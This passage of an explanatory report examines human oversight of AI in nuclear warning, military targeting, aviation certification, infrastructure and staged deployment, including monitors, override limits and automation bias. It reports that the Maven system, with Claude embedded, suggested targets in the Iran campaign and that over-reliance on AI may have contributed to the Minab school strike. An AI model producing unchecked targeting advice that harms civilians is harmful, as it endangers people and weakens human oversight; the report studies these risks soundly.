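The rules provided little protection in the first two cases, because they allowed both crews to fire in self-defence if they believed they were under attack, and both sincerely believed it. Rogers also thought he could lose his ship if he waited. Petrov had slightly more room for error, because radar would have detected real missiles some minutes later. Soviet leaders would then have had less time to respond, but probably still some.

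A second source is valuable because false warnings can easily outnumber real attacks. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once a century. Only about one warning in 100 would be real. Now suppose a separate sensor detects 95% of real attacks and mistakenly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. If it confirms the warning, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 90%. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. An officer with only the first system must either believe a warning that is probably false or risk catastrophe by ignoring it. The second sensor usually gives the officer a good answer within minutes.

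As with an AI and its monitor, these figures hold only if the two sensors fail for different reasons.

### Does Petrov show that a human in the loop is enough?

Petrov's case is good evidence that a person can bring in knowledge that nobody put into the machine, such as the fact that five missiles would be a strange way to start a nuclear war. An automatic rule to treat every report from Oko as an attack would have failed that night, so it was right to have someone there. The case does not establish the more reassuring lesson many people draw from it, that a warning system is safe as long as a person stands between the machine and the weapons.

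There is much weaker evidence that such a person will usually succeed. People caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but if they caught only 37% of such alarms, they would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. These successes therefore show with 95% confidence only that the catch rate is above roughly 37%. Even that figure is generous, because we remember these alarms partly for how they ended, and a bad enough failure might have left nobody to record it.

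These cases also cannot show how well anyone could distinguish a false alarm from a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would have the same perfect record, but would also dismiss the warning of a real attack. To measure how well officers can distinguish the two, an organisation would have to test them on realistic simulations of both, without telling them which was which.

Petrov's reasons for doubt would also be less helpful with some AI systems. He distrusted Oko partly because it was new, and his successors would have had less reason to distrust it after years of correct reports. If a system wrongly predicted a large and plausible attack, the error would be harder to recognise than Oko's report of five missiles. Automation bias makes people more likely to accept such reports. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that the time available to verify an alert and consult others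 is now shorter than at any point since the Cold War.

### Proposals for nuclear command

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia has since told the countries in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp call the US-China agreement a valuable first step. They also report that putting AI into nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon compared with using it for planning and intelligence analysis.

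The two countries returned to the subject in September 2026, when Xi met President Donald Trump. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that AI must stay under human control, while the United States announced in its own account a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. None of this comes with enforcement or verification.

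The 2024 statement rules out a machine that decides to launch by itself. But Rogers had full control over the decision to fire, as did the crew that shot down the Tornado. A leader who ordered a nuclear strike because of a false warning would still be complying with the statement. Another article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also assesses the risks from AI in non-nuclear weapons, which a promise about launch decisions does not cover.

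AI could also remove the safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980. If one model combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment before officers see either, they may think they have several sources when they have only one. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that failures could compound as AI spreads through nuclear command. He is a retired US general who was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in intelligence analysis.

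The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and regular studies of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), NTI argues that older reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that governments can adequately test them. NTI also questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

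These reviews are promising because they cover the whole chain. A good one could have revealed NORAD's risky message format before the chip failed. A country can also conduct one without waiting for its rivals to agree. But the results would probably be secret, so a review might make one country's weapons safer without reassuring any other country.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, proposes going beyond national measures. It argues that human authority over launches will mean something only if cooperative security agreements turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. Other proposals give an idea of what these could include:

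- Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes both.
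- The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for regular reporting and independent audits of AI in nuclear operations.
- Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, mentions physically separating launch systems from networks that run analytical AI, with data passing only one way between them.

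Jiang's shared definition is probably the most urgent of these, since without one, two governments can make the same promise while giving their machines very different authority. The earlier cases suggest that the definition should require an officer to be able to check at least one sensor without going through the AI, have a stated minimum time to do so, and regularly practise with warnings that turn out to be false. Physical separation would help prevent a machine from launching a weapon, but it would not stop the AI from giving a wrong assessment to the person who can launch one.

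These safeguards are all hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software. Political progress is also slow. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

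### AI and the strike on the school in Minab

As NTI points out, militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and targeting in conventional wars. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons during the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

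That same day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Klare reports more than 170.

News organisations have reported several explanations, mostly from unnamed officials:

| Report | Explanation |
|---|---|
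| The Washington Post (2026), March | Probably an intelligence error about the target, according to an initial inquiry |
| Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, March | Human error |
| The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times | An analyst's note went unnoticed, and military systems were not connected to each other |
| The Straits Times, relaying a Bloomberg investigation | Flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed |

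Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both human and AI failures could have contributed. People could have let the database go out of date and then relied on an AI system that used it, without anyone checking the result against newer information.

By mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had published no finding about AI's part in the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon described it as ongoing. Sources said senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The US military is known to have used AI on a large scale to select targets in this war, and investigators reportedly think over-reliance on AI contributed to this strike. Nobody outside the government can yet check what,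 if anything, Maven recommended about the school.

In Minab, an independent source was available and easy to check. Semafor notes that a closer look at satellite imagery, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike, and cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Reviewers may have been shorter of time. If 50 reviewers each spent ten hours on 1,000 suggested targets, each target would get half an hour. That is long enough for an internet search, if someone thinks to do one, but perhaps not for working out how old each piece of intelligence is.

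The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. To establish what part AI played, the report would have to include what the system displayed about the site, which data it used, how long people spent reviewing the target, and whether any of them consulted a source the system had not already used.

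## Obtaining approval in civil aviation, the military and infrastructure

An organisation that has tested an AI system and fitted it with a monitor and an override usually still needs approval to put the system into service. The value of that approval depends on how independent the approver is and how easily someone can waive the rules.

| | Who must be convinced | Main evidence | Who is independent of the developer | Who may waive the rules |
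|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | The FAA, EASA or another regulator | Safety assessment, development records, tests | The regulator, though manufacturers' staff do much of the checking | The regulator, usually after a public request |
| US autonomous weapons | Three senior defence officials, at two stages | Realistic tests, operator training, legal review | The Pentagon's operational test office, in part | The deputy secretary of defence |
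| Infrastructure | Often only the operator | Risk assessment and documentation | Often nobody before deployment | In the EU, a national authority, for a limited time |

### Why the aviation software standard fits badly

Airliner manufacturers usually get their software approved by following DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. The FAA and EASA accept it as one way, though not the only way, to comply with their rules. If a software failure could be catastrophic, developers must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author has to do the checking.

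One objective concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. This is laborious in a program with thousands of such decisions, but it often exposes unnecessary code or an unwritten requirement.

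A neural network can pass the same check almost immediately. Its program may consist of a few short loops that multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero. A single image would probably produce both positive and negative totals, so it would run every line and take every branch, giving full coverage. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and this coverage does not measure how well the tests have exercised them.

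### What regulators propose instead

EASA's 2024 guidance adds steps for machine-learned components. Developers first define the operating conditions that the data has to cover, so they can check the data against them. After training and testing the model, they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because conversion often rounds the weights and can change some outputs. Someone also has to verify the data and the training process independently.

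In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems up to Level 2, where a person supervises directly, so it provides no way to approve a system that acts alone. Its requirements are general, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

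The FAA has published less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assess learned AI before approval but would have to keep reassessing learning AI. The FAA wants to start with lower-risk uses and work within existing aviation rules where it can. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it. These principles are sensible, but the roadmap doesn't set specific requirements that a manufacturer could show it has met.

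SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are trying to provide the missing method in a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It focuses on models trained before installation. After several delays, the standard was still a draft in late 2025, and neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have formally accepted a final version since. Acceptance can be slow even after publication. The American body RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, and the FAA recognised it in July 2013.

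Until then, applicants have to agree a method with the regulator project by project. Regulators can write special conditions for designs that existing rules did not anticipate. This approach is flexible, but the manufacturer may know far more about the technology than the officials setting the conditions. The FAA also authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. These employees know the design better than outsiders, but Boeing employees did this work on the 737 MAX while their company had an interest in finishing on time.

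A manufacturer can ask the FAA for an exemption from a rule. It has to explain why the exemption is in the public interest and why safety would not suffer, and the FAA normally invites public comment. In 2023 Boeing requested an exemption for the smallest 737 MAX, whose engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine housing. Boeing proposed to rely on pilots to switch the system off in time while it developed a permanent fix. It withdrew the request in January 2024 after objections, including one from a US senator. Because the request was public, people outside the FAA could challenge the assumption that pilots would switch the system off in time.

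These routes cover equipment on aircraft. For air traffic tools such as SMART, the FAA is both the operator and the overseer.

### Arguing for safety with a safety case

Where no standard fits, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that regulators and industry increasingly turn to such arguments for novel technology, because these set out what has to be true of the system without prescribing how to show it. A safety case for the hypothetical arrivals tool from earlier sections could contain this chain:

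- Claim: controllers accept at most one dangerous suggestion for every 25 million the tool makes.
- Argument: the tool makes at most one dangerous suggestion in 250,000, and controllers miss at most one in 100 of those. Multiplying the two gives one in 25 million.
- Evidence: the tool made 750,000 suggestions on recorded traffic, none of them dangerous, and controllers in a simulator rejected all 300 dangerous suggestions that testers had planted.

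Each test supports its part of the argument with 95% confidence. Confidence in the combined claim is lower, because either limit could be wrong, but it is still at least 90%.

The argument also depends on side claims, Bloomfield and colleagues' term for statements that explain why the evidence supports the claim. Here the developer has to show that the recorded traffic resembles future traffic, that both tests used the current version, and that controllers are no more likely to miss errors in situations where the tool is more likely to make them. Safety cases often omit side claims, so a reviewer should look for them first.

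Bloomfield and colleagues ask developers to write down "defeaters", which are reasons their argument might fail. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the controllers may have been unusually alert because they expected planted errors. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a stormy shift in which controllers accepted one dangerous suggestion in ten. The developer then has to find more evidence, narrow the claim to calm weather, or give it up.

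Critics of safety cases object that the developer already knows the conclusion and only has to find an argument for it. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that BAE Systems' safety case for the aircraft was undermined because people generally assumed it was safe anyway. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption, and it missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

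A good and common remedy for a developer's optimism is to have someone independent attack the safety argument. A reviewer could write a counter-case that tries to prove the system unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, in the team's own templates. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not challenged the work properly. A reviewer therefore needs enough time, access to the raw evidence and the power to withhold approval. Even then, someone usually has to judge when a doubt no longer matters, because methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument are still being researched.

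### Who approves an American autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

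Before fielding, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires them to verify that:

- operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures
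- lawyers have reviewed it.

The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons systems does not set a tolerable failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Two reviewers could therefore accept the same test record for different reasons, or disagree about it without either being wrong. The directive's wording on human judgement is similarly open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

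Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. The exemption is reasonable in that a crew under missile attack may have no time for individual decisions, and these weapons still go through ordinary testing. But Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption, and senior reviewers might have asked how that mode would perform with many friendly aircraft nearby.

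The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers targeting software. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover software that commands a drone swarm by itself, but not a tool that recommends a thousand targets for people to approve, however little time they have for each. Just Security argues for tightening the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

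### The test office and the waiver

All the senior reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. The most independent of them is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The director approves the operational test plans for major programmes and others under the office's oversight, and judges whether the tests were rigorous and realistic enough.

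In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut this office from 94 people to about 45, and estimated that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year. The cut left fewer people outside the armed services who can question a test plan or notice that a trial was too easy. It did not directly reduce testing, because the services run most of the tests themselves. The directive's requirements stayed the same, while the Pentagon was buying more autonomous systems for the office to examine.

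The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon must still meet the testing requirements, which are in a separate section.

Outsiders can rarely check how these reviews work in practice. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" three years later. Congress sees more because the Pentagon must report to the defence committees each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it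 approves and deploys.

### The changes of 2026

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. The doctrine could influence which weapons commanders ask for, although it does not approve any. Bloomberg News reports that it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them, and warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. The newest public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which can be true of current systems even if the doctrine correctly describes future ones.

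On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it.

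The same order gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, so the new weapons policy was due a month before the methods for checking whether a weapon complies with it. The order also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Troops need that assurance in battle, but a developer who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery then has to persuade the military to stop using the system.

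On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. The president can create the command without a new law, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the procurement powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

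A Senate defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. The command would know its weapons well and could test them quickly. But its success would depend on fielding many of them, so its tests would need an outside check more than most. The office that could provide one has lost half its staff. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July, so the Senate committee may also want firmer limits.

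### The Pentagon's case for speed and its critics

Hegseth argues that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In his order, Trump blames earlier administrations for excessive bureaucracy while rivals developed autonomous weapons with little regard for oversight. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. CSIS slightly overstates this point, since it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems but acknowledges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself.

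Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone equipment in a memo of 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days. A military service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

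It is right to count delay as a risk. Suppose a counter-drone system would save one life a month. Testing it for three more months would then lead to three more deaths, but would be worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people. The ban on repeated reviews is also reasonable, as long as the conditions are the same. A system that passed its review at a desert base may be much more dangerous near a civilian airport. Officials must also sign an explanation when they refuse a request, but the reported principles include no such requirement for approvals, which makes approval the easier choice.

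Critics worry most about mistakes that fast approval would miss. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting tools from attacking American troops. He added that allies might respond to an accident by restricting the use of their bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to trick "hastily fielded systems" into causing one. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations, can imagine AI choosing targets, but told a conference that people must first be confident it will use violence only where they intend (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). EPIC, a civil-liberties group, dismisses the order's commitment to constitutional rights as lip service (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

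The two sides partly agree about evidence, since both would use exercises to judge systems. CSIS wants the military to gain experience in its own exercises, where it controls the conditions, and to expand autonomy as it learns where systems fail. The leaders setting up the new command promise that weapons "will not be declared ready on paper". They will decide which ones to buy in quantity based on results from competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk.

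Exercises and combat are good tests of whether a weapon is effective, but they are much less informative about rare mistakes. If a weapon completed 300 exercise engagements without attacking its own side, that would show with 95% confidence only that it makes that mistake in fewer than 1% of engagements. A force that used it 10,000 times could still hit friendly troops or civilians up to 100 times. Combat would eventually provide more data, but those mistakes would kill people, and investigators might not learn of all of them. The Pentagon could keep most of the speed it wants by giving interim approval for narrow uses, such as areas with no friendly aircraft or civilians, and asking for more evidence before anyone uses the weapon elsewhere.

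### Infrastructure: guidance without an approver

A water company often needs no permission to let AI adjust its pumps. Nuclear plants are an exception, because a regulator has to license them. For most other plants, the main international advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which American and Australian cyber security agencies published in December 2025 with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines.

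The agencies ask operators to understand how AI can fail, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and make sure people can oversee it. They advise against using large language models to make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the plant's control network to the AI, so that the AI has no direct access to that network. An operator who does this can get advice from an AI system without letting a fault or an intruder in that system open a valve. The protection is weaker if staff enter the system's recommendations without checking them.

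Operators should also ask suppliers whether a product contains AI and insist on being able to switch the AI off. A supplier can add AI to equipment in a routine update, so the operator may never have decided to deploy it.

The guidance is voluntary, so operators need no waiver to depart from it and nobody checks compliance. An operator would have to appoint its own independent reviewer. A reviewer who reports to the plant's safety director would probably find it easier to object than one who reports to the manager whose budget includes the savings from AI.

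### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI, which includes safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

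These duties cover much of what makes an override usable, and the Act is unusual in naming automation bias. But the duties concern what people are able to do, and the Act does not require anyone to measure how often people catch dangerous errors or whether they have enough time. A supplier could provide a clear display, training and a stop button for a system that fails before anyone can press the button. It can also be impossible to stop a system safely, for example when an electricity grid needs continuous balancing.

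For infrastructure, suppliers generally assess their own compliance without an outside body. A national authority can allow a system into service before the assessment is complete, for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or key infrastructure. The Act does not apply to military systems, and it affects aviation mainly through EASA's rules, which must take its requirements into account.

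The duties for infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and lifts, to 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The delay also gives suppliers more time to sell systems that need not comply, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Regulators will then have to decide whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

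## Widening the system's role in stages, and withdrawing it

An approval rarely has to cover everything an AI system might eventually do. In a staged handover, the organisation widens the system's authority or operating conditions one step at a time, and takes each step only if evidence from the last one supports it. The organisation also decides beforehand what would make it reverse a step.

The hypothetical arrivals tool from earlier sections could go through five stages. It would start in shadow mode, running on live traffic while the organisation records its suggestions and nobody acts on them. A few trained controllers would then start using its advice. In the third stage, the tool would send turn instructions directly to aircraft after a controller approved each one. It would then act alone in light traffic and good weather, and finally in a wider range of conditions.

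| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Evidence that should open the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Clear errors, missing data and slow answers on live traffic | How people and traffic would respond | Few enough clear errors in each kind of weather and traffic, and an explanation for each |
| Advice to a few trained users | Whether people understand the advice and reject planted errors | How busier or less interested staff would use it | A measured rejection rate for dangerous advice under light and heavy workloads |
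| Action on approval | Outdated approvals, and faults in how the system carries out actions | What happens when nobody checks | A low enough rate of dangerous proposals, including those that people blocked |
| Action alone in narrow conditions | Failures that people used to correct, and whether the monitor and fallback work | Behaviour outside those conditions | A long enough clean record for this version, with few near misses |
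| Action alone in wider conditions | Problems specific to the new conditions | Failures too rare for the miles or hours so far | Nothing further to open, but the same checks continue |

Moving the tool from acting on approval to acting alone needs particular care, because until then people have been correcting its mistakes. Suppose it proposes 100 dangerous turns. Controllers reject 99 and approve one, and a cockpit warning then prevents a collision. No accident occurs, but the tool acting alone would have sent all 100. The organisation therefore has to count every dangerous proposal as a failure of the tool, even if a person blocked it.

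Many systems should never reach the last stage. If a tool delivers most of its benefit as advice, giving it more authority adds risk for little gain.

### What shadow mode cannot show

Shadow mode is safe because nobody acts on the tool's output, but this also limits what testers can learn. Suppose the tool suggests turning one flight left, and the controller slows a different flight instead. A minute later, the tool receives the traffic that the controller's choice produced, so testers never see what the suggested turn would have led to. If each suggestion would leave aircraft slightly closer together than a controller would, the log will contain hundreds of these suggestions but not the crowding they would have caused together.

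Other people would also have reacted to the system's actions. A pilot, for instance, might have refused a turn towards a storm cloud. On roads, an automated vehicle's actions inevitably affect what human drivers do, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions*. Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* raises the question of whether drivers will learn to exploit cautious cars, for example by refusing to give way because they know the car will stop. Shadow mode cannot test this, because a person is still driving the car.

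Shadow mode is much better for testing predictions than for testing decisions. If the tool forecasts where an aircraft will be in two minutes, testers can compare the forecast with where the aircraft went. Salako and Muhammad explain that testers can use later observations to determine whether a decision was right only if neither the decision nor an intervention changes the future they need to observe. A forecast that nobody acts on meets this condition. If the tool chooses a turn that nobody flies, the condition isn't met, and testers would have to simulate what would have followed, including other people's responses.

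### Needing operation to justify operation

Shadow mode and small trials therefore leave a gap in the evidence that only real operation can fill. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a circular problem in which a developer needs confidence that a self-driving car is safe to justify deploying it on a large scale, but can gain that confidence only through such a deployment.

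They illustrate the gap with a hypothetical developer who simulates 10 billion miles, using 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks the simulation with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings. If there are 50 kinds of event that rare, about 18 will be missing, and a fleet will meet one of them roughly every 5.4 million miles. Simulating more miles would not help if nobody thought to include these events. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) gives the example of a Google car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair using a broom to chase a duck.

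Koopman and Wagner propose deploying a system on a reasonable expectation of safety instead of proof, an approach they call positive trust balance. The developer tests as much as practicable, follows sound engineering standards, uses feedback from operation to fix problems and reduce uncertainty, and maintains a strong safety culture. The developer must respond to near misses as well as accidents, and must not use the promise of later updates to justify a low initial standard.

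This approach is better than waiting for proof that may never come, especially if the system would prevent accidents that human drivers cause. But it relies partly on the company's promise to stop its service if the feedback is bad, in place of evidence, and nobody can test in advance whether the company will keep that promise when stopping is expensive. A regulator can reduce this problem by writing the promise into the permit and listing specific events that end or narrow the permission.

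The approach is also much easier to defend on a small scale. Suppose a robotaxi is ten times as deadly as human drivers. A hundred cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would cause about one death every two years, while 10,000 cars would cause about 55 deaths a year. A developer who is very uncertain about how safe its cars are could reasonably ask to run a hundred of them.

### The risk to bystanders

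Even a small pilot can harm people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians on a street where a robotaxi is being tested. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, argue that people exposed to such tests deserve some of the protections already given to subjects of medical trials. They propose public reporting of harmful events, informed consent, and rules for ending the experiment.

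Learner drivers, to whom pedestrians never consented either, are an imperfect precedent for positive trust balance because society has long experience of how people drive after instruction and a short test. Koopman and Wagner themselves point out that no such experience connects an AI's test results with its judgement in unfamiliar situations.

A company cannot ask everyone who might cross a public street for consent. A city or regulator can decide on their behalf, but it needs the information and the power to refuse. *Mutual Benefit* proposes that developers share their test data with the public, which would help outsiders check whether a pilot is going well. The bystander objection is a strong reason to keep early pilots small, publish their failures and compensate anyone they injure, though it does not rule out every pilot. The objection is stronger when the developer expects the benefits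 to come later and to go to other people.

### Confidence bootstrapping

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how large each step can be. In confidence bootstrapping, limited confidence justifies limited operation, and if nothing goes wrong, that experience justifies more operation. The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, so the assessor only has to state a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, it fails with an unknown probability q on each run, and the assessor assumes the value of q that gives the worst forecast.

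Let x = (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system survives n runs. Its chance of surviving those and kn more is x^(1+k). By Bayes' theorem, a system that has already survived n runs will survive kn more with probability:

R = [P + (1 − P) × x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Suppose P is 90% and the organisation plans another n runs, so k = 1. Dividing top and bottom by 0.1 gives R = (9 + x²)/(9 + x). To find the worst case, set the derivative to zero:

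x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so x = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487

Putting this value back into the formula gives R ≈ 97.4%. If the organisation plans only n/10 more runs, the minimum is at x ≈ 0.371, and R is about 99.6%.

The worst case is a system with roughly an even chance of surviving the first n runs, because a more dangerous system would probably have failed already and a safer one would probably survive the next n runs too.

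The same formula gives the worst-case chance of no failure for larger steps and weaker prior confidence:

| Size of the next step | With 90% prior confidence | With 50% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| n | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 5n | 94.0% | 65.2% |
| 10n | 92.7% | 59.6% |

An assessor with 50% prior confidence has to take steps ten times smaller to get the same 97.4% as one with 90%.

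Small steps limit how much risk the organisation takes on before it looks at the evidence again. Ten steps of n/10 runs add up to the same n runs as one large step, so the worst-case chance of at least one failure is still 2.6%. But with small steps the organisation can stop after the first failure. If a large fleet takes the whole step at once, a fault could cause several accidents before anyone has understood the first.

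A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which supports five times as much further operation at 95% confidence, or another ten years for those five vehicles. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the same allowance lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the allowance above 15 months. An operator can therefore control risk through the production schedule as well as the software.

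### Where the calculation stops working

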